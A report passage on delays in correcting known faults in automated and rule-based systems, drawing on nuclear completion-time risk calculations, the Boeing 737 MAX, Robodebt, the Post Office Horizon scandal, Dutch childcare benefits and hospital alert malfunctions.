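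The guide also gives a measure of the risk that builds up during a completion time. Engineers use a model of the plant to estimate how often its reactor core would suffer damage, first with the equipment working and then with it out of service. The difference between these frequencies, multiplied by the duration of the outage, is the added probability of core damage:

Δ*P* = (*F*₁ − *F*₀) × *t*

Suppose a failed pump raises the frequency of core damage from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 10,000 a year, and the repair takes 72 hours. The increase is 9 in 100,000 a year and 72 hours is 0.0082 of a year, so the outage adds about 7 in 10 million to the probability of core damage.

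Under the 2011 guide, the NRC considers an addition of less than 1 in a million small for a single outage. The pump repair is within that threshold and could take up to 97 hours before exceeding it. A second threshold, for the probability of a large early release of radioactive material, is ten times stricter. When an operator asks for a one-time extension, the NRC may accept additions up to ten times larger if the operator takes effective measures to offset the risk. That would extend the limit for the pump to about 41 days.

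The thresholds above come from the 2011 revision. The NRC issued a second revision, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, in January 2021 and still listed it as the latest in February 2026, so a plant operator would have to take the current limits from that version.

The nuclear formula and EASA's table both multiply rate by time, but they allocate risk differently. EASA plans for ten defects in an aircraft's life and divides the risk among them. The nuclear threshold applies to each outage, and technical specifications do not usually limit the number of outages. If the pump failed ten times in a year and each repair took 72 hours, each outage would stay within the threshold, but together they would add about 7 in a million to a baseline yearly risk of 10 in a million. For permanent changes to a completion time, the NRC therefore also considers the effect on the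 plant's average yearly risk.

Outages can also coincide. Two pumps that back each other up may each be safe to lose for three days, but losing both at once could be many times more dangerous than the two separate calculations suggest. Longer completion times make an overlap more likely, so plants that rely on these calculations must also assess the combination of equipment out of service at any moment. A benefits office might have a similar problem if it suspended its manual checks in the same month that it installed a doubtful update.

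Shutting down a reactor also carries risk. A stopped reactor still needs cooling, so if the failed equipment is part of the cooling system, it may be safer to keep the reactor running while staff repair the equipment. The NRC allows operators to compare the two risks, but says that a large risk from shutting down does not by itself justify a longer completion time, because the operator should first look for ways to reduce the risk of both options.

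A figure such as 7 in 10 million is uncertain, but according to the NRC, uncertainty usually matters less for completion times than for changes to a plant's design. A longer repair prolongs the plant's exposure to a danger the model already includes, and operating experience gives some idea of how large that danger is. The guide also warns operators not to treat the thresholds as precise. Both points suggest that the method works best for familiar failures, such as a broken pump, and could mislead when a fault is new.

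### The Boeing 737 MAX

The fault in the Boeing 737 MAX was new. The aircraft's MCAS flight-control software could push the nose down automatically. It followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reports that investigators blamed MCAS for the dives in both fatal crashes, apparently because it received faulty data about the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

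*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the dates and death tolls of the two crashes. FlightGlobal is the source for the steps between them.

| Date | Event | Days since the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes, killing all 189 people on board | 0 |
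| 7 November 2018 | The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issues an airworthiness directive | 9 |
| 3 December 2018 | The FAA completes a risk analysis of the fault | 35 |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing all 157 people on board | 132 |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the aircraft | 135 |

The first signal came no later than the first crash, and possibly earlier, since the House Committee concluded that Boeing and the FAA had both missed opportunities before then. The directive was an attempt to contain the danger. It warned that a faulty sensor could pitch the aircraft's nose down and required airlines to make their pilots aware of the procedure for regaining control, but it did not mention MCAS. The grounding contained the danger completely. The correction took much longer, and in December 2019 Boeing was still waiting for the FAA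 to certify its updated software.

This case meets both conditions for supporting the claim that delay causes harm. Of the 346 people who died on board, 157 (45%) died after the first signal. The FAA could have prevented those deaths by grounding the aircraft, as it did three days after the second crash, even without knowing how to fix the software.

Whether it should have done so in November depends on how dangerous the aircraft seemed at the time. The December analysis projected as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the fault. It assumed that 4,800 aircraft would eventually fly and, according to the committee, that 1% of crews would not follow the directive successfully.

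The FAA defended its decisions when the committee released the analysis in December 2019. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, who had taken office that August, told CNBC that the agency had done the analysis to help decide how quickly Boeing should have to fix MCAS. The FAA would not discuss the December document in detail with FlightGlobal, but said that its review board had relied on other results from the same method when it supported the November directive, and that a further analysis on 12 March supported the grounding. Boeing said that the board had considered the directive and Boeing's own guidance to pilots sufficient until the new software was ready. It also said that its own analysis and the timetable for the fix were consistent with the FAA's analysis.

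On this account, the FAA had an interim measure in place and used a prediction of 15 crashes to decide how long that measure could last.

### One fault, two hazard rates

EASA's table gives a way to test that defence. The figures below are this report's own calculations, and they use a European method rather than the FAA's own. They assume that each aircraft flies for 60,000 hours, as EASA's guidance does, because the reports of the FAA's analysis give no service life.

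A fleet of 4,800 aircraft would then fly 288 million hours. Fifteen crashes in that time is a hazard rate of about one per 19 million hours, for which the table would permit 2,880 hours, or eleven and a half months. The second crash came four months after the directive, so leaving the aircraft in service until then was well within the European limits if the FAA's estimate was right.

The target of one catastrophe in 10 million hours permits about 29 in a fleet of that size, from all faults combined. The share for a single discovered defect is 0.72 of a crash. The 15 crashes predicted if the MCAS fault were left uncorrected for the full 60,000 hours are 21 times that share, so the fault has to be corrected within a twenty-first of the aircraft's life, or nearly a year.

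The crash record before the directive implies a very different rate. The aircraft entered service in May 2017, 17 months before the Lion Air crash. If an average of 100 were flying during those months, for 3,000 hours a year each, the fleet would have flown 425,000 hours. One crash in that time is a rate of 2.4 per million flight hours, which is above the grounding limit. Even without that limit, the table would permit only 64 hours.

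The permitted time is therefore 45 times longer under the FAA's assumption than under the crash record. The directive may explain part of the gap, since the crash record covers crews who had received no warning and the FAA's estimate covers crews who had. For both rates to be right, the warning would have had to make the aircraft 45 times safer.

The FAA's crash estimate depended heavily on its assumption about how often crews would fail. If 15 crashes represent the 1% of emergencies in which the crew fails, there would be 1,500 emergencies over the life of the fleet, or one in every 192,000 flying hours. The results below keep that rate fixed and change only the share of crews who fail.

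| Basis | Hazard rate per flying hour | Permitted time (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of crews fail (the FAA's assumption) | 1 in 19.2 million | 2,880 hours, or 11.5 months |
| 5% fail | 1 in 3.8 million | 576 hours, or 10 weeks |
| 10% fail | 1 in 1.9 million | 288 hours, or 5 weeks |
| 25% fail | 1 in 768,000 | 115 hours, or 2 weeks |
| 50% fail | 1 in 384,000 | None; ground the aircraft |
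| Crash record to October 2018 | 1 in 425,000 | None; ground the aircraft |

If one crew in ten had failed, the permitted average would have been five weeks, and the aircraft would have reached it in mid-December. At a failure rate of about 38%, the table requires grounding the aircraft instead of allowing time for a fix. The crash record fits a figure near the bottom of this range. About two emergencies would be expected in 425,000 hours, and one of them ended in a crash.

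But one crash is weak evidence for any rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 17 million to 1 in 76,000, a more than 200-fold range, and the FAA's rate falls just below it. The estimate from the crash also assumes an average of 100 aircraft. An average of 200 would halve the rate and permit 128 hours, a little over two weeks. Assuming a service life of 30,000 hours would double the rate implied by the 15 crashes and halve the risk budget, which would cut the permitted time from 2,880 hours to 720.

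The second crash, which came after the directive, suggests that the FAA's estimate was too low. If about 300 aircraft were flying between the directive and that crash, the chance of another crash in that period was 1.6% at the FAA's rate. The FAA may have been unlucky, but it is more likely that far more than 1% of crews would have failed.

In November 2018, before the second crash, the FAA could rely on either an estimate that allowed most of a year to correct the fault or a short, alarming record that allowed only days or weeks. EASA's instruction to use reasonably cautious assumptions would have favored the record, at least until tests with ordinary crews had shown that the procedure worked. The same guidance lists the crew's skill in applying procedures among the assumptions behind an aircraft's certification, and warns that experience may prove such assumptions wrong. The NRC's guide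 cautions plant operators against relying too heavily on compensatory measures, such as better procedures and training. The FAA's directive was such a measure, and it did not name the system to which pilots were supposed to respond.

### What an AI operator would need

The operator of an AI-dependent system could use the same method to calculate how long a known fault may remain, but it would need a hazard rate, a count of exposure and the power to stop the system.

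The hazard rate is easy to estimate when errors are common and leave records. The benefits office could count its wrong cuts once it knew what to look for. The rate of rare, serious failures is much harder to estimate. If testers run an AI agent *n* times and see no disaster, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million clean runs under realistic conditions. The rate may also change when the supplier updates the model or when someone discovers how to trigger the fault on purpose. If a company relies on employees to catch the agent's mistakes, the estimate also depends on how often they miss one, and the company could be as wrong about its reviewers as the FAA probably was about pilots.

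For a given hazard rate per task, the time allowed for a correction depends on how many tasks the system carries out. Suppose that a company will accept a 1% chance that a known fault causes a disaster before it is corrected, and that the hazard rate is 1 in 10 million per task. If the company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, the risk reaches 1% in 2.4 hours. An aircraft with the same rate per flying hour could keep flying for six months. EASA's rule against diluting the risk also applies. If the fault affects only agents that can transfer money, the company should count only those agents' tasks. A developer that has released its model for anyone to download may not know how many tasks the model carries out.

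A developer may also be unable to stop copies of its model that run on other people's computers, in which case nothing would happen when a time limit ran out. Companies that run a model on their own servers can suspend it, though their customers may depend on it as a reactor depends on its cooling system. The law already sets deadlines for reporting some AI incidents, but reporting a fault does not correct it.

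Somebody also has to decide how much harm is tolerable. Aviation regulators could start from decades of accident statistics and a target that most passengers would probably accept. No such target exists for wrong benefit cuts, but an office could choose one. If the invented office had allowed 500 wrong cuts for each error discovered, its program would have reached the limit two and a half weeks after the complaint in week 30. That was about a week and a half before the engineer found the cause and almost four weeks before the director believed it. The office could have stayed within the limit only by suspending the automatic cuts while the complaint was still unexplained.

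## Why do public bodies leave known errors in place for years?

The director of the invented benefits office accepted that her program was wrong six weeks after the first complaint. Three real public bodies took years to accept their errors. Australia's welfare department demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people on the basis of a faulty calculation. The UK's Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls that existed only in its accounting software. The Dutch tax authority reclaimed a whole year's childcare benefit from parents who had small gaps in their paperwork.

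| | Robodebt (Australia) | Horizon (UK) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Yearly pay spread evenly over fortnights | Bugs that created false shortfalls | Full repayment for partial gaps in proof |
| First signal | Late 2014, before the program began | 2006 at the latest | March 2017 at the latest |
| Recognition | September to November 2019 | December 2019 | June to October 2019 |
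| Stop | November 2019 | Most prosecutions ended around 2013 | October 2019 |
| Harm after the first signal | All of it, or about three quarters if counted from 2017 | Probably more than half of about 1,000 prosecutions | No reliable count |

The Australian and British systems followed fixed rules. The Dutch authority also used a statistical model to select applications for checking, but most of the financial damage came from a legal rule that officials applied afterwards.

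### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The program that became known as Robodebt took a person's yearly pay from the tax office, divided it evenly over the period the employer had reported, and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and properly claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. If her employer had reported her pay as covering the whole year, the program would give her an income of $500 in all 26 fortnights. It would then treat her as having failed to declare $500 in every fortnight on benefits, and demand money back.

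Evidence against this method existed before the program began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with it. In the same year, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared averaged debts with manual calculations, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging. A manual version of the program began that July. By September 2016 an online version was sending out 20,000 letters a week, whereas staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year before Robodebt.

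The first signal came before the error began, so the latent period was zero and the whole life of the program counts as correction delay. A less strict observer could start the count later. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone, and the table shows the time to that announcement from six different dates.

| Counting from | Date | Delay until the announcement |
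|---|---|---|
| Start of the manual program | 1 July 2015 | 4 years 4 months |
| Errors widely reported in the press | Beginning of 2017 | 2 years 10 months |
| Tribunal ruling that averaging was unlawful | 8 March 2017 | 2 years 8 months |
| Draft advice from an outside law firm | 14 August 2018 | 15 months |
| Solicitor-General's opinion reaches the department | 24 September 2019 | 8 weeks |
| Minister receives the opinion | 29 October 2019 | 3 weeks |

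Former ministers have said that the government stopped the program when it learned of the problems. Only the last two rows of the table could support this claim. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), issued by the government that replaced theirs, calls the claim demonstrably false.

The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt found that the program's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017 (overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). The government response lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so 81% came after the problems became apparent.

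The number of averaged debts can be roughly estimated, though not every review led to a wrong debt. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had received debts based on averages. In the next version of the program, about 52% of the people who got a first letter ended up with a debt, and in later years between 52% and 66% of debts involved averaging. If those rates held for all the later reviews, the department raised 250,000 to 320,000 averaged debts after the beginning of 2017, or 72% to 76% of the total. The estimate leaves out the manual program of 2015 and 2016, and one person could have several debts. The estimated total of 350,000 to 420,000 debts is close to the 381,000 people the government later refunded.

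The department could have prevented those later debts, because it partly did so from February to August 2017, when it stopped applying averages to people who had received a letter but had not finished their review. Victoria Legal Aid's timeline records that a Senate committee recommended in June that the government put the whole program on hold, but the department went back to averaging.

### Horizon

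Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Post Office branches from 1999. Sub-postmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfall it showed. According to Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry*, the Post Office wrongly prosecuted around 1,000 sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2013. About 236 people went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

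In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that the Horizon software contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely. One bug affected branches from 2000 until Fujitsu fixed it in 2006. By 2006 at the latest, people at Fujitsu had evidence that Horizon could show money missing when none was. The Post Office's insistence that Horizon's figures were reliable was the more damaging error, and fixing a bug did not correct it. If the prosecutions were spread evenly over the period, about 57% of them came in 2006 or later.

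The Post Office also partly contained the harm from Horizon about six years before it recognised the error, which is an unusual order. Most prosecutions had ended by about 2013, but the Post Office went on defending the system until it lost in court in December 2019. During those years, people with wrongful convictions had no explanation to take to an appeal court.

It is still partly unclear when senior managers knew about Horizon's errors. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), that volume covers compensation and the human impact, and executives' knowledge is a separate topic. But Williams did find in the first volume that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the older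 version of Horizon could make errors. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the remaining volumes could not appear before September 2026 and would probably appear later than that.

The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has since found signs of problems in Capture, an earlier accounting system. If Capture also produced false shortfalls, the Post Office may have had reason to doubt its computer records before Horizon existed.

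### The Dutch childcare benefits

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to show later that they had paid their own share of the cost. If a parent could prove only part of that payment, the tax authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The tax authority used a statistical model to help choose which applications to check, and the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this practice unlawful and discriminatory in 2020.

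In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. That August, the National Ombudsman published a similar conclusion about the same group. The responsible junior minister admitted the wrong in June 2019, and in October of that year the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount instead of everything. Parliament did not see Palmen's memo until October 2020.

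Two parliamentary inquiries followed. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the cabinet resigned over it a month later. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024) traced Dutch anti-fraud policy further back and warned that similar injustice could happen again.

The Dutch case is weaker evidence about delay than the other two. The authority had been reclaiming whole years of benefit since long before 2017, so if Palmen's memo was the first signal of the error, much of the harm had already happened. But parents had been contesting the rule in court for years, and on a stricter reading their appeals were an earlier signal.

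### Rulings that helped only one person

Australians who disputed a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 it ruled that averaging income was unlawful because it gave too little evidence of a debt, and it overturned other debts on similar grounds. The department applied each ruling to the person who had appealed, looked for better evidence of that person's income, and kept averaging for everyone else.

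The government did not appeal the tribunal's first-level decisions, which were not published. An appeal would have gone to a second level, where the arguments became public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the lack of appeals left the Department of Social Services "shielded from the adverse publicity". Under the two departments' rules, however, Human Services was supposed to refer a case to Social Services if it disagreed with a ruling on a significant point of law, and Social Services would then consider an appeal.

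The official in charge of appeals admitted she had never read the March ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She also accepted that by not appealing, the department had in effect conceded the ruling was correct.

A ruling by the Federal Court would have been much harder to ignore. Madeleine Masterton filed a case there on 4 February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. In March government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish what she owed. Rather than defend averaging in court, the department used other evidence to reduce her debt to nothing, hoping the case would end without a ruling. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, sued in June, and her case ended in November when the court declared that averages alone could not prove a debt.

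People with good records and legal help are the most likely to sue, so an agency that settles with them ends the cases most likely to expose the error. Settling is not in itself a sign of bad faith. It spares the claimant a trial, and an agency that believes its method is sound may reasonably decide that one small debt is not worth the lawyers' fees.

The Post Office also sometimes paid people to keep quiet. Martin Griffiths, a sub-postmaster whom it had falsely accused of stealing £100,000, took his own life in 2013. The inquiry heard that the Post Office paid his widow £140,000 in stages and had her sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to the NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. The Post Office settled a joint lawsuit by more than 500 sub-postmasters for £58 million, but too late to prevent a general ruling. The judge had already heard the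 evidence about Horizon, and he published his judgment a few days after the settlement.

The Dutch parents, by contrast, did get general rulings, but for years the rulings went against them. The Council of State held that the law required full repayment, and lower courts followed it. Officials could then tell the parliamentary inquiry that they had applied the law as the highest court read it. General rulings shorten the delay only when they are correct, because a wrong ruling gives lower courts and officials a reason to stop questioning how the law is read.

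### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, staff who saw a mismatch between two sets of income records had to investigate it themselves. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with five-year-old payslips, although the department's website told people to keep theirs for six months. The first letters left out the telephone number of the responsible division so that people would reply online.

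This was unfair, and it also hid the error. In the 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond. Some had moved house, and others had left the benefits system years earlier. The program applied the average when they did not respond, so people who knew nothing about a debt were recorded as owing one. When critics pointed out in early 2017 that about 20% of the first letters had led to no debt, the department denied that this was an error rate. It was right in a narrow sense, because the 20% counted only people who had managed to show they owed nothing, and many of the other 80% had debts that were wrong.

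Officials defended the arrangement by saying they used averages only as a last resort, after people had had a chance to correct the figures. In 2017 an in-house lawyer at Social Services endorsed this argument without citing any legislation or case law. The Royal Commission rejected it because a missing reply does not show what a person earned. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud put claimants in a similar position.

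Sub-postmasters faced the same demand with even less evidence. The Post Office read their contracts as making them liable for any shortfall they could not explain, but only Fujitsu had the technical records that might have explained it. Lee Castleton blamed Horizon for his shortfall and defended himself in the High Court without a lawyer. In 2007 the court ordered him to repay about £26,000 and cover £321,000 of the Post Office's costs, a warning to others who might have blamed the system.

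English criminal law made the problem worse. Since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise, which defendants usually have no way to obtain. The Post Office also investigated and prosecuted the cases itself, although it was the supposed victim of the thefts. An independent prosecutor might have asked Fujitsu harder questions, but might also have trusted Horizon.

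Accurate data made Robodebt more credible. The tax office's yearly figures were often right, and people who logged in to check them often confirmed them. The error came from dividing those figures into fortnights, a step the letters did not explain.

### Savings that had already been counted

The Australian government had written Robodebt's savings into its budget before the program started. It expected to save $4.77 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22. The program saved an estimated $406 million and cost $971 million to build, run and close, so taxpayers lost about $565 million.

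The Royal Commission concluded that the pressure to deliver the promised savings ruled out stopping. A proposal to end averaging in 2017 would have required a minister to explain a large gap in the budget. The Human Services minister at the time believed that Cabinet's decision bound him. The commission accepted that he believed this, but thought he could still have investigated and raised his concerns with a more senior colleague.

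By then the department was learning that the program would save far less than expected, because the online system had failed and the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer questions. On financial grounds alone, the program might have ended early, so the expected savings better explain why it started than why it lasted until 2019. The Dutch authority was under similar pressure, because the government expected its campaign against fraud to pay for itself.

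### Legal advice that led nowhere

The Australian departments received at least four warnings from lawyers. SBS reported from the commission's hearings that Social Services had its own advice from 2014 but did not give it to Human Services, which had asked for advice on data matching but never directly asked whether averaging was lawful. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the bill but never asked for a final version. The official who had commissioned the advice said she told two colleagues about it, but both denied this and the commission believed them.

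In March 2019 government lawyers reached a similar view in the Masterton case and recommended getting further advice, possibly from the Solicitor-General. Human Services took five months to send him the question. He answered on 24 September that averages alone could not support a debt. The head of Human Services passed his opinion to the minister after five weeks and to Social Services after six. The commission did not accuse her of bad faith, but suggested that she may have hesitated partly because both departments had long discouraged people from delivering bad news.

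The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they will not. The departments left the Clayton Utz advice in draft. Under the recommended rule, somebody would have had to finalise it or record the reasons for not doing so by mid-November 2018, a year before the program stopped. A determined official could still have rejected the advice.

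In July 2013, a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office did not give this advice to the people already convicted, and their lawyers obtained it only in 2020. The Court of Appeal relied on the advice in 2021 when it quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*.

Australia also had an outside watchdog, but its investigation prolonged the delay. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in early 2017 and asked Social Services for its legal advice. The department first sent only the favourable advice from 2017. When the Ombudsman pressed for more, it also sent the 2014 advice, falsely explaining that Human Services had since changed the process. His April report found that the program's rules reflected the law, and ministers and officials cited it against their critics for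 more than two years. An inspector who relies on the inspected body for evidence can end up giving official approval to a doubtful program.

### Fear of blame

An organisation that admits a repeating error also admits that every past decision of the same kind may be wrong. For Australia, this meant refunding $746 million and cancelling a further $1.75 billion in debts. While the department waited, each new batch of debt letters made admitting the error more expensive.

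The evidence that officials thought this way is mostly indirect. The Royal Commission inferred that the chief lawyer at Human Services avoided giving candid advice in 2018 because her superiors would have asked why she had not given it in 2017. She had assured the department's new head that a decision-maker may rely on the best evidence available. The commission also inferred that the previous head kept quiet about the misleading 2015 Cabinet proposal, knowing that the minister wanted the program, but she called her failure to correct it an oversight.

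The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated both women, three other officials and the former minister Scott Morrison. It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corruption, including the chief lawyer and the former head of the department. It referred neither Withnell nor Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions they had made were inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

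The two deceptions helped the program to start and to survive the year when it was most at risk, but much of the delay came from people who left a document unread or assumed that someone else would raise the problem. The deceptions do not explain why the Clayton Utz draft stayed unfinished in 2018 or why it took five months to put a question to the Solicitor-General.

Paula Vennells, the former chief executive of Britain's Post Office, told the inquiry in 2024 that she had been too trusting and that colleagues had not given her important information. The Post Office (2025) has since said that it did not listen to postmasters and that many people made harmful choices over two decades. Police are investigating 53 people and hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.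 Until those cases end, some of the people who know most about the delay have a strong reason to say little about it.

### When organisations do give up an algorithm

The three scandals are a biased sample, because governments rarely hold inquiries into errors that agencies corrected within a month. Researchers have tried to study a wider range of cases.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson et al., 2024) analysed 40 cases in which an organisation stopped designing or using an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. It found that campaigns against the algorithms usually passed through six phases, often going back and forth between them: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Robodebt had passed through the first three by early 2017, when newspapers were running many stories about people with wrong debts and welfare groups had explained the cause. Dialogue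 and decision then took almost three years. In that case at least, better detection would have achieved little, because the people in charge already had the evidence and were disputing it.

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden and colleagues studied 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had cancelled or paused. The reasons, often several at once, included agencies' own doubts about whether a system worked, criticism from campaigners, press investigations and lawsuits. Some agencies therefore do give up a system without a court order. Both studies cover only systems that somebody stopped, so neither can show how many faulty ones are still running or which kind of pressure works fastest.

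A 2018 audit found that face-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products about six months after the audit came out. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for that group.

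The comparison suggests that public naming speeds up correction, but it is not an experiment. The named companies may have differed from the others in relevant ways. They also knew which test they had failed, so they may have improved more on that test than in ordinary use. IBM said in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that inferred gender.

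The named companies had competitors and could release a new version without refunding anyone. Robodebt's critics named the welfare department in every major newspaper, but welfare recipients could not take their claims elsewhere, and correcting the error meant refunding hundreds of millions of dollars.

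## What happens when a rule goes out of date and the system keeps applying it?

An outdated rule starts out right and becomes wrong later, unlike Robodebt's averaging, which was wrong from the day the program began. The software shows no error message when the rule becomes wrong, because it is still working as designed.

Rules go out of date because the facts, the science or the surrounding computer system changes. For example, a new drug comes on the market, and a hospital's list of similar drugs starts to include it by mistake. Kidney specialists stop trusting a formula they used to recommend. A technician gives a drug a new code number, and a rule that looks for the old number misses it.

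A hospital may need only a day to change a rule it wrote itself. If the rule came with purchased software, the hospital has to wait for the supplier's update, and the supplier may be waiting for a professional body to revise a guideline. Other rules, like the Dutch demand for full repayment of childcare benefit, need a vote or a court ruling to change. The person who sees the bad advice often can't make any of these changes. Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, finds that Australian law still expects doctors to catch errors in the software that advises them, which leaves much of the legal risk with people who cannot correct the rule.

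### Hospital alerts that stopped appearing

Many hospitals use *clinical decision support*, software that compares a patient's record with rules and shows the doctor a reminder or a warning. The alerts described here follow fixed rules and use no machine learning. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They used the number of alerts on normal days to estimate how many should have appeared during each failure.

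| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Alerts missing or extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's code number changed | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 missing |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | An outside drug-classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra |
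| All reminders | A software upgrade had an unintended effect | A few days | 859,182 extra |

Only the amiodarone alert was an outdated rule in the strict sense. Amiodarone can damage the thyroid, so the hospital wanted patients taking it to be tested every year. The rule identified the drug by code 40. In November 2009 the drug's code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

The change to the drug's code had no visible effect for a year. Patients already taking the drug kept code 40 in their records, so their alerts still appeared. New patients had code 7099, but their alerts were not due until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as old patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. About 29% of the expected alerts were missing over the whole period, and none of the doctors could see that an alert had failed to appear. In February 2013,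 one of the researchers tried to demonstrate the alert to an audience, but it did not appear for several test patients. The hospital corrected the rule the next day.

The correction delay was one day, counting from that demonstration. A stricter count starts in November 2009, when anyone could have seen the mismatch by comparing the rule with the new list of codes, and makes the delay more than three years. Either way, a faster repair team would have made almost no difference.

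The amiodarone failure prompted the team to graph all 201 active alerts, and the lead-test alert stood out because it had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values counted, so no child could meet them. Staff were supposed to record every change in a database, but it had no entry for this one. The automatic log was also faulty, so the team had to restore backup tapes to find out what had happened. Someone had later removed the two conditions, again without recording it, which corrected the error before the team knew it existed.

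When a fault produced extra alerts, doctors noticed at once. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms and cervical smears. Doctors also complained almost immediately about the antiplatelet alert, which recommended drugs such as aspirin to patients who already took them. The technical teams still needed most of the 19 days to trace the fault to the outside service. Nearly all of the delay therefore came after the fault was discovered, whereas a missing alert can go unnoticed for years and then be corrected in a day.

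These figures are for alerts rather than patients, and one patient can set off the same alert many times. A doctor may also order the test without a reminder. Prictor cites research in which clinicians ignored or disabled between 49% and 96% of alerts, so many of the missing alerts might have had no effect. The lead alerts for one-, three- and four-year-olds kept working, so some of the children probably had a test later. The hospital's failures are good evidence of how long an error can go unnoticed, but they do not show how much harm the errors did.

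Prictor's example of a Korean hospital comes closer to showing harm. The hospital had installed software to block dangerous doses of high-risk drugs, yet doctors still placed nine orders above the maximum dose. Staff then found and corrected an error in the program, after which no more such orders got through.

The Boston hospital was probably not unusual. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital software, and 27 had seen at least one malfunction. Eighteen blamed some malfunctions on changes to codes or data fields. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, but only nine from routine testing. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey cannot show how common the problem is. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found similar patterns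 across different organisations and record systems.

### A drug with a new use

Varenicline is a pill that helps people stop smoking. In 2021 the US drug regulator approved a nasal spray of the same drug for dry eyes. At one healthcare organisation, an alert suggested treatment for smokers who were not already receiving any, and the alert's list of treatments included every product containing varenicline. The spray joined that list automatically when it entered the drug database, so the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray for their eyes.

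*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases, including this one, in which a rule ignored how a patient takes a drug. One of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray, which prompted him to check his organisation's lists. Without the advertisement, the error could have lasted much longer.

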